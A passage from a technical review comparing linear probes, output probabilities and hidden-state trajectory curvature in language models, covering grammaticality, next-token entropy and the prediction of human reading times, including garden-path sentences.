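| SyntaxGym | AUC | 0.52–0.54 | 0.58–0.69 |

The probe did better on every test. Its advantage on BLiMP pairs ranged from about 1 point in OLMo-3-7B to 13 points in Gemma-2-9B. When the same sentences were mixed together, the advantage was 10 to 21 points.

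The advantage also depended on the type of grammatical error. The next table shows accuracy on BLiMP pairs for five of the 12 types.

| What the pairs test | Probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Words like "ever", which usually need a negative or a question | 67–72% | 80–91% |
| Which objects or subjects a verb can take | 65–73% | 79–85% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 79–88% | 88–97% |
| Agreement of "himself", "themselves" and similar words | 98–99% | 90–98% |
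| Leaving out repeated words (ellipsis) | 82–89% | 71–78% |

Probability did better than the probe on ellipsis and on words like "themselves" in all six models. Two sentences that differ only in "themselves" and "itself" suit a comparison of probabilities because the context strongly predicts one of the words. When Wang and colleagues mixed the sentences together, the probe equalled or beat probability for all 12 types in every model.

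When tested on six other languages with the Llama and Gemma models, the English-trained probes had an AUC at least as high as probability's in every case. In Russian, probability did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.44 to 0.47, compared with 0.58 to 0.65 for the probes.

Dutch minimal pairs were an exception. Probability was more accurate than the probe at identifying the correct sentence in all four models, with accuracies of 75% to 86% compared with 69% to 84%. The probe still had the higher AUC when the Dutch sentences were pooled. So even on the same sentences, the better method can depend on whether scores are compared across unrelated sentences or only within pairs.

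Probes trained on other languages transferred poorly, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.60 in Llama-3.2-1B. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because English dominates the models' internal representations. But they trained these probes on the other languages' benchmarks instead of on damaged sentences, which may also explain the difference.

The results reversed for plausibility. The probe was much worse than probability at choosing the plausible sentence in pairs like "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where both sentences are grammatical. This suggests that the probe had learned something closer to grammaticality than to general oddness. Hidden states may still contain information about plausibility, since the probe's training data had no labels for it. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) compares models' internal representations with people's ratings of how likely events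 are, and concludes that the representations reflect those judgments.

### Is the probe just measuring probability?

The probe's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with log-probability, with rank correlations ranging from 0.09 in Llama-3.2-1B on SyntaxGym to 0.47 in OLMo-3-7B on CoLA. Wang and colleagues gave the probe the sentence's average log-probability as an extra input, but this did not consistently improve its performance.

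These results show that the probe isn't a copy of the probability score, but they don't show that the two have separate sources. Under the theory of Hu and colleagues, even a perfect test of grammaticality would correlate weakly with probability across unrelated sentences, because most of the variation in probability comes from the messages the sentences convey. The extra input may also have been redundant. A linear regression from the hidden states to the average log-probability had an R² of 0.51 to 0.73, so the probe's original input already contained much of this information.

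Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, ran a more direct test as part of a study of 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They used mass-mean probes, which are simpler than logistic regression. If μ₁ is the average hidden state of the grammatical training sentences and μ₀ is the average for the ungrammatical ones, then

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

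p(grammatical | x) = σ(θᵀx)

where x is the hidden state of a new sentence after centring. Suppose that the averages are (1, 2) and (−1, −2). The direction θ is then (2, 4). A sentence with state (3, −1) scores 2 × 3 + 4 × (−1) = 2, so the probe labels it grammatical, with a probability of 0.88. Logistic regression can adjust each weight to fit the labels, whereas a mass-mean probe depends only on the two averages. It therefore has fewer ways to exploit quirks in the training data.

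To separate probability from grammaticality, Li and Kim trained some probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable 20% and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable 20%. A probe that relied on probability would learn the wrong rule from these examples and should fail on ordinary sentences. Compared with ordinary training, though, average accuracy changed by only −3.2 to +6.1 points, depending on the model. The probes therefore don't seem to rely on the total probability of the sentence.

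A probe might still respond to one very surprising word, which can have little effect on the probability of a long sentence. Inserting a random word like "fringe" creates this kind of surprise. But "battle" in "The actor won the battle" is also less expected than "award" would be, and Wang and colleagues' probe did poorly on such pairs. A fuller test would compare the probe with both the highest and the average surprisal in each sentence.

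### One direction for many kinds of error

Li and Kim trained their main probes on 1,600 sentences at a time from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested them on the 67 sets of sentence pairs in BLiMP. They counted a probe as successful on a set if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels, and by at least 5 points. The probes succeeded on between 13.4% of the sets (9 of 67), in Pythia-14M, and 94.0% (63 of 67), in Qwen3-14B.

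They also compared the two sentences in each pair, as Wang and colleagues had done. Depending on the model, the probe's average accuracy was between 13.4 points lower and 6.9 points higher than that of probability. The probe did better relative to probability in larger models, with a correlation of 0.79 between the difference in accuracy and the logarithm of the number of parameters. Probability was the better method on pairs overall, though the probe overtook it in some of the larger models. The probe was more accurate on some sets in nearly every model, and probability was consistently more accurate on others.

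In another experiment, Li and Kim trained a probe on one BLiMP set and tested it on others. Probes for the word before the error ("dogs" in "These dogs likes to jump") found no useful signal, as expected, but probes for the word with the error ("likes") or the final full stop did. Leaving out tests on the same type of error as in training reduced accuracy by only about 4 points at the error and 2 at the full stop. Accuracy was 14 and 7 points higher, respectively, when the training and test sentences had the same type of error. The direction therefore seems to combine a general signal with signals specific to particular errors.

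Detecting ungrammatical sentences overlapped slightly with detecting implausible ones. Li and Kim tested the grammar probes on 26 sets of grammatical sentences that differed in properties such as plausibility, truth or how easy they were to imagine. The probes succeeded in 11.2% of these tests, compared with 55.9% when they were tested on grammar. Probes trained on the other properties succeeded in 11.5% of tests on grammar.

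To see whether this overlap explained the main result, they computed a direction φ for the other properties and removed it from the grammar direction:

θ′ = θ − [(θ·φ)/(φ·φ)]φ

If θ is (2, 4) and φ is (1, 0), then θ′ is (0, 4), so the probe can no longer use the first coordinate. Removing the directions for the other properties tested in this way barely affected accuracy on grammar, but removing the average direction of other grammar probes reduced it to about chance. Most of the grammar signal is therefore separate from those properties.

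### Form, meaning and argument roles

In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained probes on meaning as well as grammar. They used base and chat versions of three models, with minimal pairs in English, Chinese and German. A typical grammar pair was "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". For meaning, they used pairs like "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture".

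The probes scored higher on average than probability, which scored higher than prompting. On syntax, the probes reached 97% and prompting reached 56.1%. All three methods did better on grammar than on meaning, and the probes found grammatical information in earlier layers. The German results were poor, possibly because many of the sentences were very long.

He et al. conclude that probability underestimates how much information the models encode. The comparison doesn't fully support this, because they trained and tested the probes on different sentences from the same benchmarks. A probe could learn a shortcut that works only for sentences built from the same template. The scores also measure different things. The probability test compares the two sentences in a pair, while the probe labels each sentence separately and is scored by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms.

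They tried to allow for shortcuts by training a probe on random vectors, one for each sentence, and correcting the original score:

corrected score = raw score × (1 + (0.5 − random score)/0.5)

If the raw score is 0.90 and the random score is 0.55, the corrected score is 0.81. The formula can produce impossible values, since a raw score of 0.95 and a random score of 0.45 give 1.045. A more serious problem is that the correction would miss shortcuts based on particular words, because random vectors contain no information about the words. If a word occurs only in the unacceptable sentences, a probe on real hidden states can use it, but a probe on random vectors can't.

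In *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) show how such a shortcut can arise. They applied surprisal and probes to the same verbs in three kinds of sentence pair to study whether models keep track of who did what to whom.

| Change | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the nouns | which customer the waitress served | which waitress the customer served |
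| Replace a noun | which illustrator the author had hired | which readers the author had hired |
| Change the verb | The hearty meal was devoured | The hearty meal was devouring |

When the sentences in a pair differed in their verb, the probes had almost perfect accuracy in every model and layer. But the plausible verbs ended in "-ed" and the implausible ones in "-ing", so a probe could succeed by detecting the ending alone. The surprisal effect was also largest for these pairs, but it is harder to interpret than the other surprisal effects because it compares two different words, which may differ in frequency.

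The other two changes keep the verb the same and are more informative. In GPT-2 small, surprisal at the verb rose when replacing a noun made the sentence implausible, but not when the nouns swapped roles. Probes on the same model did little better than chance in both cases. This may be because each probe had only about 216 training examples, while each hidden state has 768 numbers.

Probes were more accurate in larger models, reaching about 70% in GPT-2 medium and 80% to 90% in RoBERTa-large. In RoBERTa, accuracy on swapped nouns fell from 90% in earlier layers to 70% near the final layer, so information about the nouns' roles may become harder to extract just before the model makes its prediction. RoBERTa processes the words after the verb as well as those before it, so this result may not apply to decoders.

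Lee and colleagues also found an attention head (one of the separate attention calculations in a layer) in GPT-2 small that gave the verb's subject a weight of about 0.53 and its object less than 0.20, whether or not the sentence was plausible. The model seemed to identify the subject correctly, even though swapping the nouns had no clear effect on the verb's surprisal. They suggest that the model has difficulty combining these roles with the verb's meaning. The evidence is indirect, because they chose the head for its attention to subjects.

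### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers score the sentences. Comparing each ungrammatical sentence with a grammatical one that has nearly the same message removes the effect of the message. This helps probability more than the probe, because the message affects probability more. On BLiMP with Llama-3.2-1B, probability has an AUC of 0.61 on mixed sentences and an accuracy of 0.79 on pairs, while the probe's figures are about 0.74 and 0.84. Pairing therefore cuts the gap between the methods from about 13 points to 5.

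A probe's performance also depends on what it was trained on. Wang and colleagues tested whether a direction learned from grammar also detects implausible sentences, and found that it did so poorly. The probes built by He and colleagues were trained on examples of meaning, to test whether any direction can separate sensible statements from false ones, and they judged meaning better than probability did.

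The choice of layer may explain why Wang and colleagues reported a larger advantage for probes than Li and Kim did. They searched for the best layer and standardised each coordinate, whereas Li and Kim always used the final layer and only centred the states. A mass-mean probe can't reduce the weight of a coordinate with extreme values, so outliers could add noise to its score. Li and Kim attribute their lower accuracy to the simpler probe and the fixed layer.

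Model size also affects the comparison, but perhaps mainly among small models. Li and Kim tested models as small as 14 million parameters, while the smallest of Wang and colleagues' six models has about 1 billion. Among those six, size alone doesn't predict the probe's advantage, which was smaller for OLMo-3-7B than for Llama-3.2-1B.

Li and Kim use the final layer, where the next-token log-probabilities usually determine the normalised state. A linear probe on that state is therefore equivalent to a weighted sum of those log-probabilities. If the probe detects an error from the state at the full stop, the error must also have changed the probabilities of the tokens that could come next. The sentence's own probability can miss this change because it includes only the tokens in the sentence.

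So a final-layer probe that beats sentence probability is using information that is in the output but that the usual score ignores. The output may contain this information because errors tend to occur together, so an error in one sentence helps to predict errors in the next. Li and Kim mention a similar explanation for how models represent truth, but say that nobody has yet tested it for grammar. The argument about the final layer doesn't apply to middle layers, so Wang and colleagues' probes may use information that never reaches the output.

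### Do labels give probes an unfair advantage?

A probe is trained on thousands of labelled examples, while scoring sentences by their probability requires none. The probe could therefore learn a distinction from the labels that the model itself doesn't make. For example, a researcher could train a probe to detect, with some success, whether a sentence has an even number of words, but that wouldn't show that the model uses this distinction.

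The probes can detect errors they weren't trained to find, which is the best evidence that they don't rely on a shortcut specific to one dataset. Wang and colleagues trained probes on random insertions, deletions and shuffles, and these probes also detected agreement errors. In the reverse test, probes trained on BLiMP separated normal from damaged sentences with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98. Li and Kim's probes transferred between types of error and, in the Llama models, between languages with only a small loss in performance.

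Shuffled labels and random vectors are weaker evidence. A probe trained on shuffled labels shows what accuracy to expect by chance, but shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any misleading cue. If all the ungrammatical sentences contained "itself", the shuffled probe would still score about 50%, while the real probe could score well just by detecting that word. Li and Kim's test is better because it uses real labels and real hidden states from the word before the error.

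As another kind of control, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to recover parse trees from 32 models. Better recovery did not predict higher accuracy on BLiMP pairs across the whole benchmark. For some agreement errors, the study also compared whether the probe found the link between the subject and its verb with whether the model succeeded on the pair. The two results matched only 40% to 60% of the time.

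Their control probe had to recover similarities in meaning between words with the same part of speech, which requires no knowledge of sentence structure. Its accuracy nevertheless correlated strongly with the models' performance on irregular word forms. A probe's accuracy can therefore correlate with models' behaviour simply because some models have better hidden states in general. These results concern parse trees, not grammaticality, but they are a reason not to treat a probe's accuracy as a measure of what the model can do. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the direction that a probe finds.

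The fairest comparison would train two classifiers on the same labelled sentences, one using the hidden states and the other using the surprisals of all the tokens and the full next-token distribution at the full stop. Wang and colleagues added only a single average log-probability to their probe, which is much less information. If the classifier trained on the outputs did as well as the probe, the probe's advantage would come from the labels and from how the probabilities were summarised. If it did worse, the difference would be better evidence that the hidden states contain information about grammar that the outputs lack.

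## What does the path of hidden states through a sentence add?

Distances and probes describe a model one word at a time. The hidden states of successive tokens form a path, and researchers need no labels or second sentence for comparison to measure how sharply it turns at each token.

According to the straightening hypothesis, a decoder arranges its hidden states so that the path through a sentence bends less, which makes the next state easier to predict from the previous ones. If this is right, curvature should be related to entropy and surprisal. But a very close relationship would make curvature redundant, because any run of the model already gives entropy and surprisal exactly.

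### Measuring curvature

Let xₖ be the hidden state at token k in one layer. The step to the next token's state is

vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ

and the curvature is the angle between successive steps:

cₖ = arccos[(vₖ · vₖ₊₁) / (|vₖ| |vₖ₊₁|)]

Suppose three successive hidden states are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 1). The steps between them are (2, 0) and (1, 1), which have a dot product of 2 and lengths of 2 and 1.41. The cosine of the angle between the steps is 2/2.83 = 0.71, so the path turns by 45°. An angle of 0° means the path continues straight, and 180° means it reverses direction.

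A path through unrelated points turns by about 120° on average, not 90°, because the point shared by two consecutive steps is added in the first and subtracted in the second. If the points have d independent coordinates with a variance of 1, the dot product of the two steps is about −d and each step has a squared length of about 2d. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore about −1/2, which corresponds to 120°.

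Rotating all the hidden states, doubling them or subtracting the same vector from each doesn't change the curvature, so curvature avoids some of the problems of Manhattan distance. But a coordinate that varies much more than the others can still dominate the angle.

### Straightening in GPT-2

*Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories* (Hosseini and Fedorenko, 2023) takes its hypothesis from research on vision. The pixels of a video change in complicated ways from frame to frame, but the brain may represent the video as a straighter path, which would make the next frame easier to predict.

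In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, the average curvature over 8,408 English sentences was about 120° at the input, the same as for random points. It fell by roughly 10° towards the middle layers, then stayed level in some sentences and rose again in others. An untrained GPT-2 XL showed no systematic change. The fall was greater in larger models and in models trained on more data, up to about 100 million tokens.

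Hosseini and Fedorenko also correlated each sentence's average curvature with its average surprisal, which they calculated from counts of three-word sequences rather than from GPT-2's own probabilities. The correlation peaked near layer 20 of 48, at no more than about 0.2. Sentences with straighter paths therefore tended to be less surprising, but curvature explained at most about 4% of the variance in surprisal. In the untrained model, the correlation was zero in every layer except the first.

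The pattern also appeared in BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, so straightening may not depend on training a model to predict the next token.

It is also unclear whether straightening of this size would help with extrapolation. At 110°, each step still partly reverses the previous one. If all steps have the same length, the angle must be below 60° for repeating the last step to predict the next state better than assuming no movement. Extending the line would therefore be a poor way to predict the next state in GPT-2's middle layers.

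Hosseini and Fedorenko mention another possible explanation, which is that useful information about the context changes slowly, so the hidden states do too. A simple calculation shows how little persistence this would take. Suppose each state is ρ times the previous one plus independent noise, and the overall variance stays constant. The typical cosine between steps is then

cos c = −(1 − ρ)/2

The angle is 120° when ρ = 0 and 110° when ρ = 0.32. In this process, once the current state is known, the direction of the last step doesn't help to predict the next state. Moderate persistence from token to token could therefore produce the whole fall in curvature without any extrapolation.

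Outliers at the first token could also contribute. The step away from an extreme first state is very long, and the next step is nearly at right angles to it. In a ten-token sentence, which has eight angles, lowering the first angle from 120° to 90° would reduce the average by almost 4°. This effect wouldn't appear in the untrained control if the outliers develop only during training.

Hosseini and Fedorenko avoid the outlier problem in another experiment, where they gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and let it generate the next seven. The human and generated versions share their first three tokens, so their first angle is the same. The model's continuations were straighter than the human ones from about layer 7 onwards. This is good evidence that predictable text has straighter paths, but it doesn't show that the model uses the straightness to predict. Repetition in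 the generated text could also affect the path. For instance, after "He is a", GPT-2 XL produced "very good player, he is a".

### Curvature and next-token entropy

King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, made a more direct comparison. They used the model's own entropy and measured curvature at each token as the average of the last three angles. These angles depend only on the hidden states at that token and the four before it, so curvature, like entropy, can be computed before the next token is known. They also left out the first few positions so that the first token's extreme hidden state would not affect the angles.

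In tests of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B on narrative passages and shorter sentences, tokens after a more curved path in the middle layers had higher next-token entropy. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, near the layers where the paths were straightest on average.

A correlation of 0.15 leaves almost 98% of the variance in entropy unexplained. If entropy has a standard deviation of 2 bits, using curvature to predict it reduces the typical error from 2 bits to 1.98. King and colleagues argue that a strong correlation would be unlikely because curvature reduces a path through thousands of dimensions to one number. The relationship was consistent across both models and both sets of text. In the straightest layers, curvature also correlated more strongly with entropy than the length of the hidden states or the size of the steps did.

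The relationship between curvature and entropy developed during training. King and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-2.8B from a 300-billion-token training run. The correlation was weak after 0.07% of the run and rose sharply at about 0.7%, when curvature also fell in the early and middle layers. Much else changes in a model at this stage, so the timing is weak evidence that one change caused the other.

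### Bending the path on purpose

To test for a causal effect, King and colleagues changed the hidden state at one token in a middle layer and let the model finish its computation. Each change was a fifth as long as the step to the next token. They tried 300 changes of each type per token and checked whether the changes that increased curvature also increased entropy.

| Type of change | Possible directions | Did entropy rise with curvature? |
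|---|---|---|
| Full space | Any direction | Not reliably |
| Random subspace | A randomly chosen plane | Not reliably |
| Activation subspace | The two directions in which hidden states vary most across texts | Not reliably |
| Trajectory subspace | The two main directions of the steps in this text so far | Yes |
| Planar subspace | The plane of the last two steps | Yes, most strongly |

King and colleagues conclude that entropy depends on curvature along the model's own path and not on curvature in arbitrary directions. But geometry alone could explain much of this difference. With the earlier states fixed, the angle between the last two steps changes very little unless the current state moves within the plane of those steps. Suppose the angle is 110° and the current state moves by a fifth of the length of the last step. Moving within the plane, at right angles to the last step, changes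 the angle by about 11°, while moving perpendicular to the plane changes it by less than half a degree.

In a space of 1,600 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given plane. Random changes therefore hardly affect curvature, but they can affect entropy in many other ways, which would hide any relationship between curvature and entropy. King and colleagues reweighted the samples to make the sizes of the curvature changes more similar across the five types, but this doesn't remove the other influences on entropy.

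Many random changes may also have almost no effect on the output. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, compared equally large changes to hidden states in several decoders. In almost every layer, changes in the directions that matter most for the prediction altered the output orders of magnitude more than changes in the remaining directions.

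The positive result is more informative because it shows that moving the state in a particular direction tends to raise entropy. But increasing the curvature also moves the current state towards the state two tokens earlier. In the earlier example, bending the path more at (2, 0) swings the third point, (3, 1), towards the first, (0, 0). The model may become less certain because its current state resembles an outdated one, rather than because of the bend itself.

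The effect also depended on the layer. In late layers of Pythia-2.8B, changes within the plane that increased curvature reduced entropy. They also disrupted the ranking of possible next tokens, whereas changes in the middle layers largely preserved it. King and colleagues therefore regard the reversal as a sign of general damage to the output.

### Training models to have straighter paths

King and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 100 million tokens. Some were trained with an extra penalty for curvature in layers 7 and 8 of 12, some with a reward for it, and others with neither. The penalty made the paths straighter, and the reward made them more curved.

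The straighter models had slightly lower entropy than the ordinary ones on all three test datasets, and the more curved models had slightly higher entropy on two of the three. King and colleagues measured entropy only on sentences where both the penalty and the reward had changed curvature in the intended direction.

The loss on new text, which is the model's average surprisal, was similar in all three groups. This counts against the idea that straight paths help a model predict, because the straighter models should then have had lower surprisal than the more curved ones. However, the other layers may have compensated, or the changes may have been too small to matter. When King and colleagues applied the penalty to other layers, the loss consistently got worse.

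Entropy can change while surprisal stays the same. If a model's probabilities for three possible next tokens change from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the first token comes next, surprisal stays at 1 bit while entropy falls from 1.5 to 1.36 bits. So the penalty seems to have made the models more confident without making them more accurate. King and colleagues leave open whether the extra confidence was justified.

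### When straightening follows learning, and when it doesn't

A model can also learn from the text in its context without changing its weights. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated whether paths become straighter as this happens. They measured straightening in Gemma-2-27B as the curvature in the first layer minus the curvature in a later one. Ordinary stories showed strong straightening in layers 15 to 25, and shuffling the tokens reduced it.

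The main experiment used a six-by-six grid with a different common word assigned to each of its 36 squares. A random walk between neighbouring squares produced a list of the words on the squares visited. The model received only this list, but a long enough list shows which words can follow which.

Early in the list, Gemma gave similar logits to neighbours and non-neighbours of the current word. After about 1,000 tokens, it gave neighbours much higher logits. Short test walks also had straighter paths when placed late in the list than when placed early, by 0.75 standard deviations. The test walks had not appeared before, and deliberately including one earlier in the list didn't make its path straighter, so Gemma wasn't simply copying.

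In a harder version, each of 16 hidden squares had four related words, and every visit to a square produced one of them at random. Hosseini and colleagues left out some word pairs that the grid allowed, but Gemma still learned to predict these pairs, and its paths through them became straighter.

In the original grid task, average straightening across five context lengths, from 64 to 1,024 tokens, correlated at 0.87 with the difference between neighbour and non-neighbour logits, and at 0.99 with the neighbour logits alone. Each correlation is based on only five averages, while King and colleagues' 0.15 comes from individual tokens. Averaging removes most of the variation that makes a single token hard to predict.

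Any two quantities that rise steadily with the length of the context also correlate strongly. For example, the numbers 1 to 5 have a correlation of 0.98 with their squares. With five points, a correlation must exceed 0.878 to be significant at the 5% level, so 0.87 falls just short.

The higher figure is also less relevant to prediction, because it uses the neighbour logits alone and only differences between logits affect the probabilities. The difference between neighbour and non-neighbour logits better measures how strongly Gemma preferred neighbours, and its correlation with straightening was lower.

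Straightening stopped following learning when Hosseini and colleagues used question-and-answer tasks. In one, the model saw eight examples such as "Q: Latvia" and "A: Riga", followed by a new country. They analysed only the cases that Gemma answered correctly and measured three parts of each example separately:

- In the question, straightening dropped sharply after the first example and then stayed roughly level.
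- In the fixed text between question and answer, the path became steadily straighter with more examples.
- In the answer, straightening did not change significantly.

Other tasks gave broadly similar results. In multiple-choice riddles, eight earlier examples made the path straighter through the list of options but less straight through the answer, by a standard deviation.

Answers such as "Riga" contain very few tokens, and calculating an angle requires three hidden states, so the measurements for answers may be noisy or include some of the fixed text. This could hide a small change in the country task, but it is a less convincing explanation for the large fall in the riddles.

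Hosseini and colleagues suggest that Gemma uses different mechanisms for continuing a sequence and for working out an answer, and that only the first straightens the path. They didn't test this by intervening in the model. Whatever the mechanism, curvature isn't a general measure of how well a model predicts, because a straight path may just mean that the model has reached a familiar template, and a curved path can end in a correct answer. It is safer to compare curvature between texts of the same kind.

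### Where paths depart from output uncertainty

In continuous text, curvature in the middle layers is a weak indicator of entropy. It isn't useful for estimating entropy in practice, because the same run of the model gives the exact value. Path measures are more useful where they capture something that entropy and surprisal don't.

One such measure is Barenholtz's extrapolation error, the distance between a word's extrapolated and actual hidden states. Its correlation with surprisal was only 0.044 in ordinary stories, so surprisal explains about 0.2% of its variance. This is further evidence against a literal version of the straightening hypothesis, under which words far from the extended line should have much higher surprisal.

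Sentence endings are another example. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* uses the same collection of stories as Barenholtz to compare path measures with surprisal in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter decoder. In the final layer, the path from word to word was straightest at the last word of a sentence, and surprisal peaked one word later, at the start of the next sentence.

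This is almost the reverse of what King and colleagues found. The first word of a new sentence is hard to predict, so entropy should be high at the end of the previous sentence, yet the path there was unusually straight. The results don't directly contradict each other, because King and colleagues found their relationship in middle layers and used only angles computed from words the model had already read. In the Qwen study, the angle at a sentence's last word includes the step to the first word of the next sentence, so it depends on the word whose surprisal peaks.

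The Qwen study also measured the path of a single word's hidden state from layer to layer, which doesn't depend on the next word. It calculated the average angle between the steps of this path, and the ratio of the path's total length to the straight-line distance between its ends. If a word's states in three successive layers were (0, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 1), the path would have a length of 3.41 and a straight-line distance of 3.16, giving a ratio of 1.08. Both measures fell at the last word of a sentence.

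The researchers then tested whether knowing that a word ended a sentence helped explain each measure, after allowing for the word's position, its grammatical links to other words and how well its meaning fitted the preceding words. It helped considerably with the curvature measures but only slightly with surprisal. Hidden states therefore seem to mark the end of a sentence more clearly than surprisal does.

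Punctuation may account for part of this difference. The study averaged the hidden states of all the tokens assigned to a word, including any attached punctuation. The average for a sentence's last word therefore usually includes the hidden state at the full stop, while most other words have no punctuation attached. The study also didn't compare curvature with the entropy or the full next-token distribution at the last word, either of which might mark the sentence's end as clearly.

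Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, follow surprisal itself through the layers. They use the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that first applies a learned correction to each layer's hidden state so that its prediction better matches the final one. For each word, they then calculate a resolution depth, which is the average depth at which its surprisal changes, giving larger changes more weight:

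D = Σ dᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|

Here sᵢ is the word's surprisal after layer i, s₀ is its surprisal before the first layer, and dᵢ is the midpoint of layer i on a scale from 0 (the input) to 1 (the output). The following surprisals, in bits, are invented for a four-layer model.

| | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Resolution depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-resolved word | 12 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.16 |
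| Late-resolved word | 12 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 0.77 |

Both words end with a surprisal of 5 bits, but the model reaches this value much earlier for one than the other. Riccio and Maturo found such differences in real text. Among words with similar final surprisal in GPT-2 XL, those with a high resolution depth remained more surprising through much of the network. The final surprisal doesn't include this information. Measuring it requires converting each hidden state into probabilities, so it isn't purely geometric.

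Few predictions settled early. Across ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models, for 60% to 89% of words, surprisal completed 90% of its total change only in the last fifth of the network. The tuned lens could affect these figures because it learns a separate correction for each layer, and a poor correction at one layer would look like a change in the model's prediction.

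## Which method better predicts how people read?

Psycholinguists record how long people spend on each word of a text and treat longer times as a sign that a word is harder to process. Many studies compare surprisal with hidden-state measures by how well each predicts these reading times.

A better fit to reading times is evidence about readers and how closely a model resembles them, but only indirect evidence about how the model works. For example, the number of letters in a word also predicts reading time, though it isn't a property of the model. Conversely, GPT-2's predictions might depend on a distinction that has no counterpart in people.

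Larger models predict text better, but within a family of models their surprisal usually fits reading times worse. Riccio and Maturo found this in 18 of 24 comparisons between models of different sizes. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports a similar result. N-gram models predict each word from only the last few words. In *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026), Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues object that researchers have come to value a good fit for its own sake, though models with similar fits may compute their probabilities in different ways.

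### Surprisal and ordinary text

In self-paced reading, people press a key to reveal each word, and the time between presses is the reading time. Eye-tracking gives several measures, including first fixation duration (the first look at a word), gaze duration (all looks before the eyes first leave the word) and total reading time (which adds any later returns). A difficult word often also slows people down on the next word or two, an effect called spillover.

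The usual test adds surprisal to a regression that predicts reading times from word length and frequency, and checks whether the fit improves. Surprisal has done well on this test. Riccio and Maturo cite work by Wilcox and colleagues (2023) in eleven languages, and an analysis by Shain and colleagues (2024) of more than 2.2 million data points, in which reading time rose in proportion to surprisal. For Chinese, *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) reports that surprisal improved the fit for every model size, collection of texts and reading measure it tested, at all 40 stages of training.

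A regression with an extra predictor almost always fits its own data better, so tests on words not used to fit it are more convincing. Riccio and Maturo ran such tests with ten models and eight collections of English texts. Surprisal improved the predictions in 79 of the 80 combinations, by an average of 5.94 thousandths of a nat per word. This is roughly a 1.2% reduction in the variance that the other predictors left unexplained. The effect is reliable but small, and the improvement available to measures that only add to surprisal is even smaller.

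### The garden-path shortfall

Surprisal does much worse on garden-path sentences. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) introduced the method that most later studies use. It estimates from ordinary sentences how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, then uses that rate to predict the slowdown in garden-path sentences. If surprisal fully explains reading difficulty, the rate should be the same in both kinds of sentence.

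Huang and colleagues (2024) applied this method to self-paced reading times from about 2,000 people. They used 24 sets of sentences with NP/Z, NP/S and MV/RR versions, including the examples about the lamb. In Timkey and colleagues' summary of the MV/RR results, people took over 300 ms longer to read the disambiguating word and the next two words than to read the same words in the unambiguous control. GPT-2's surprisal for these words was about 4 bits higher than in the control. Each bit added about 2 ms to reading time in ordinary sentences, so surprisal predicted a slowdown of about 8 ms, nearly 40 times too small.

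At that rate, surprisal would have to rise by 150 bits to predict 300 ms, so the words would have to be about 10⁴⁵ times less probable. A model that assigns equal probability to every token in GPT-2's vocabulary gives each token a surprisal of only 15.6 bits.

Surprisal also predicts the wrong order of difficulty. People slow down most on MV/RR sentences, then NP/Z, then NP/S. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) tested three GPT-2 models in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, and all three predicted the largest slowdown for NP/Z. At the word after the disambiguating one, the smallest GPT-2 predicted 7% of the human slowdown for MV/RR, 15% for NP/Z and 19% for NP/S.

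Surprisal is still a reasonable measure of ambiguity in GPT-2. A rise of 4 bits means that the ambiguity made the words 16 times less probable, which is a large change in the model's output. The shortfall appears only when we convert bits into human reading time.

### Departures from a straight path

Barenholtz proposes that readers also slow down when a word turns the interpretation away from its recent direction, even if the word is predictable. Trajectory extrapolation error, the distance between a word's extrapolated and actual hidden states, uses those states as a stand-in for the reader's interpretation. For a line through the states h₁, h₂ and h₃ of the last three words, the extrapolated state is

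ĥ = (4h₃ + h₂ − 2h₁)/3

For example, the states (0, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 1) give an extrapolated state of (4.67, 1.33). If the actual state, h₄, is (4, 3), the error is 1.80.

Barenholtz tested the measure on Huang and colleagues' garden-path data and on Natural Stories, ten stories totalling about 10,000 words, with self-paced reading times from 181 people. The table shows how much adding each measure to the regression improved the AIC. All results use a middle layer and a line through three words.

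| Model | Garden paths: adding surprisal to the controls | Garden paths: then adding extrapolation error | Natural Stories: adding extrapolation error after surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | −1.9 | 10.7 | 2.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 6.5 | 1.6 | – |
| GPT-2 Large | 18.7 | 13.1 | – |
| Pythia-160M | – | – | 67.0 |
| Pythia-410M | – | – | 13.3 |

In GPT-2 Small, extrapolation error helped predict garden-path reading times and surprisal did not. But in the two larger models, surprisal improved the fit more than extrapolation error did.

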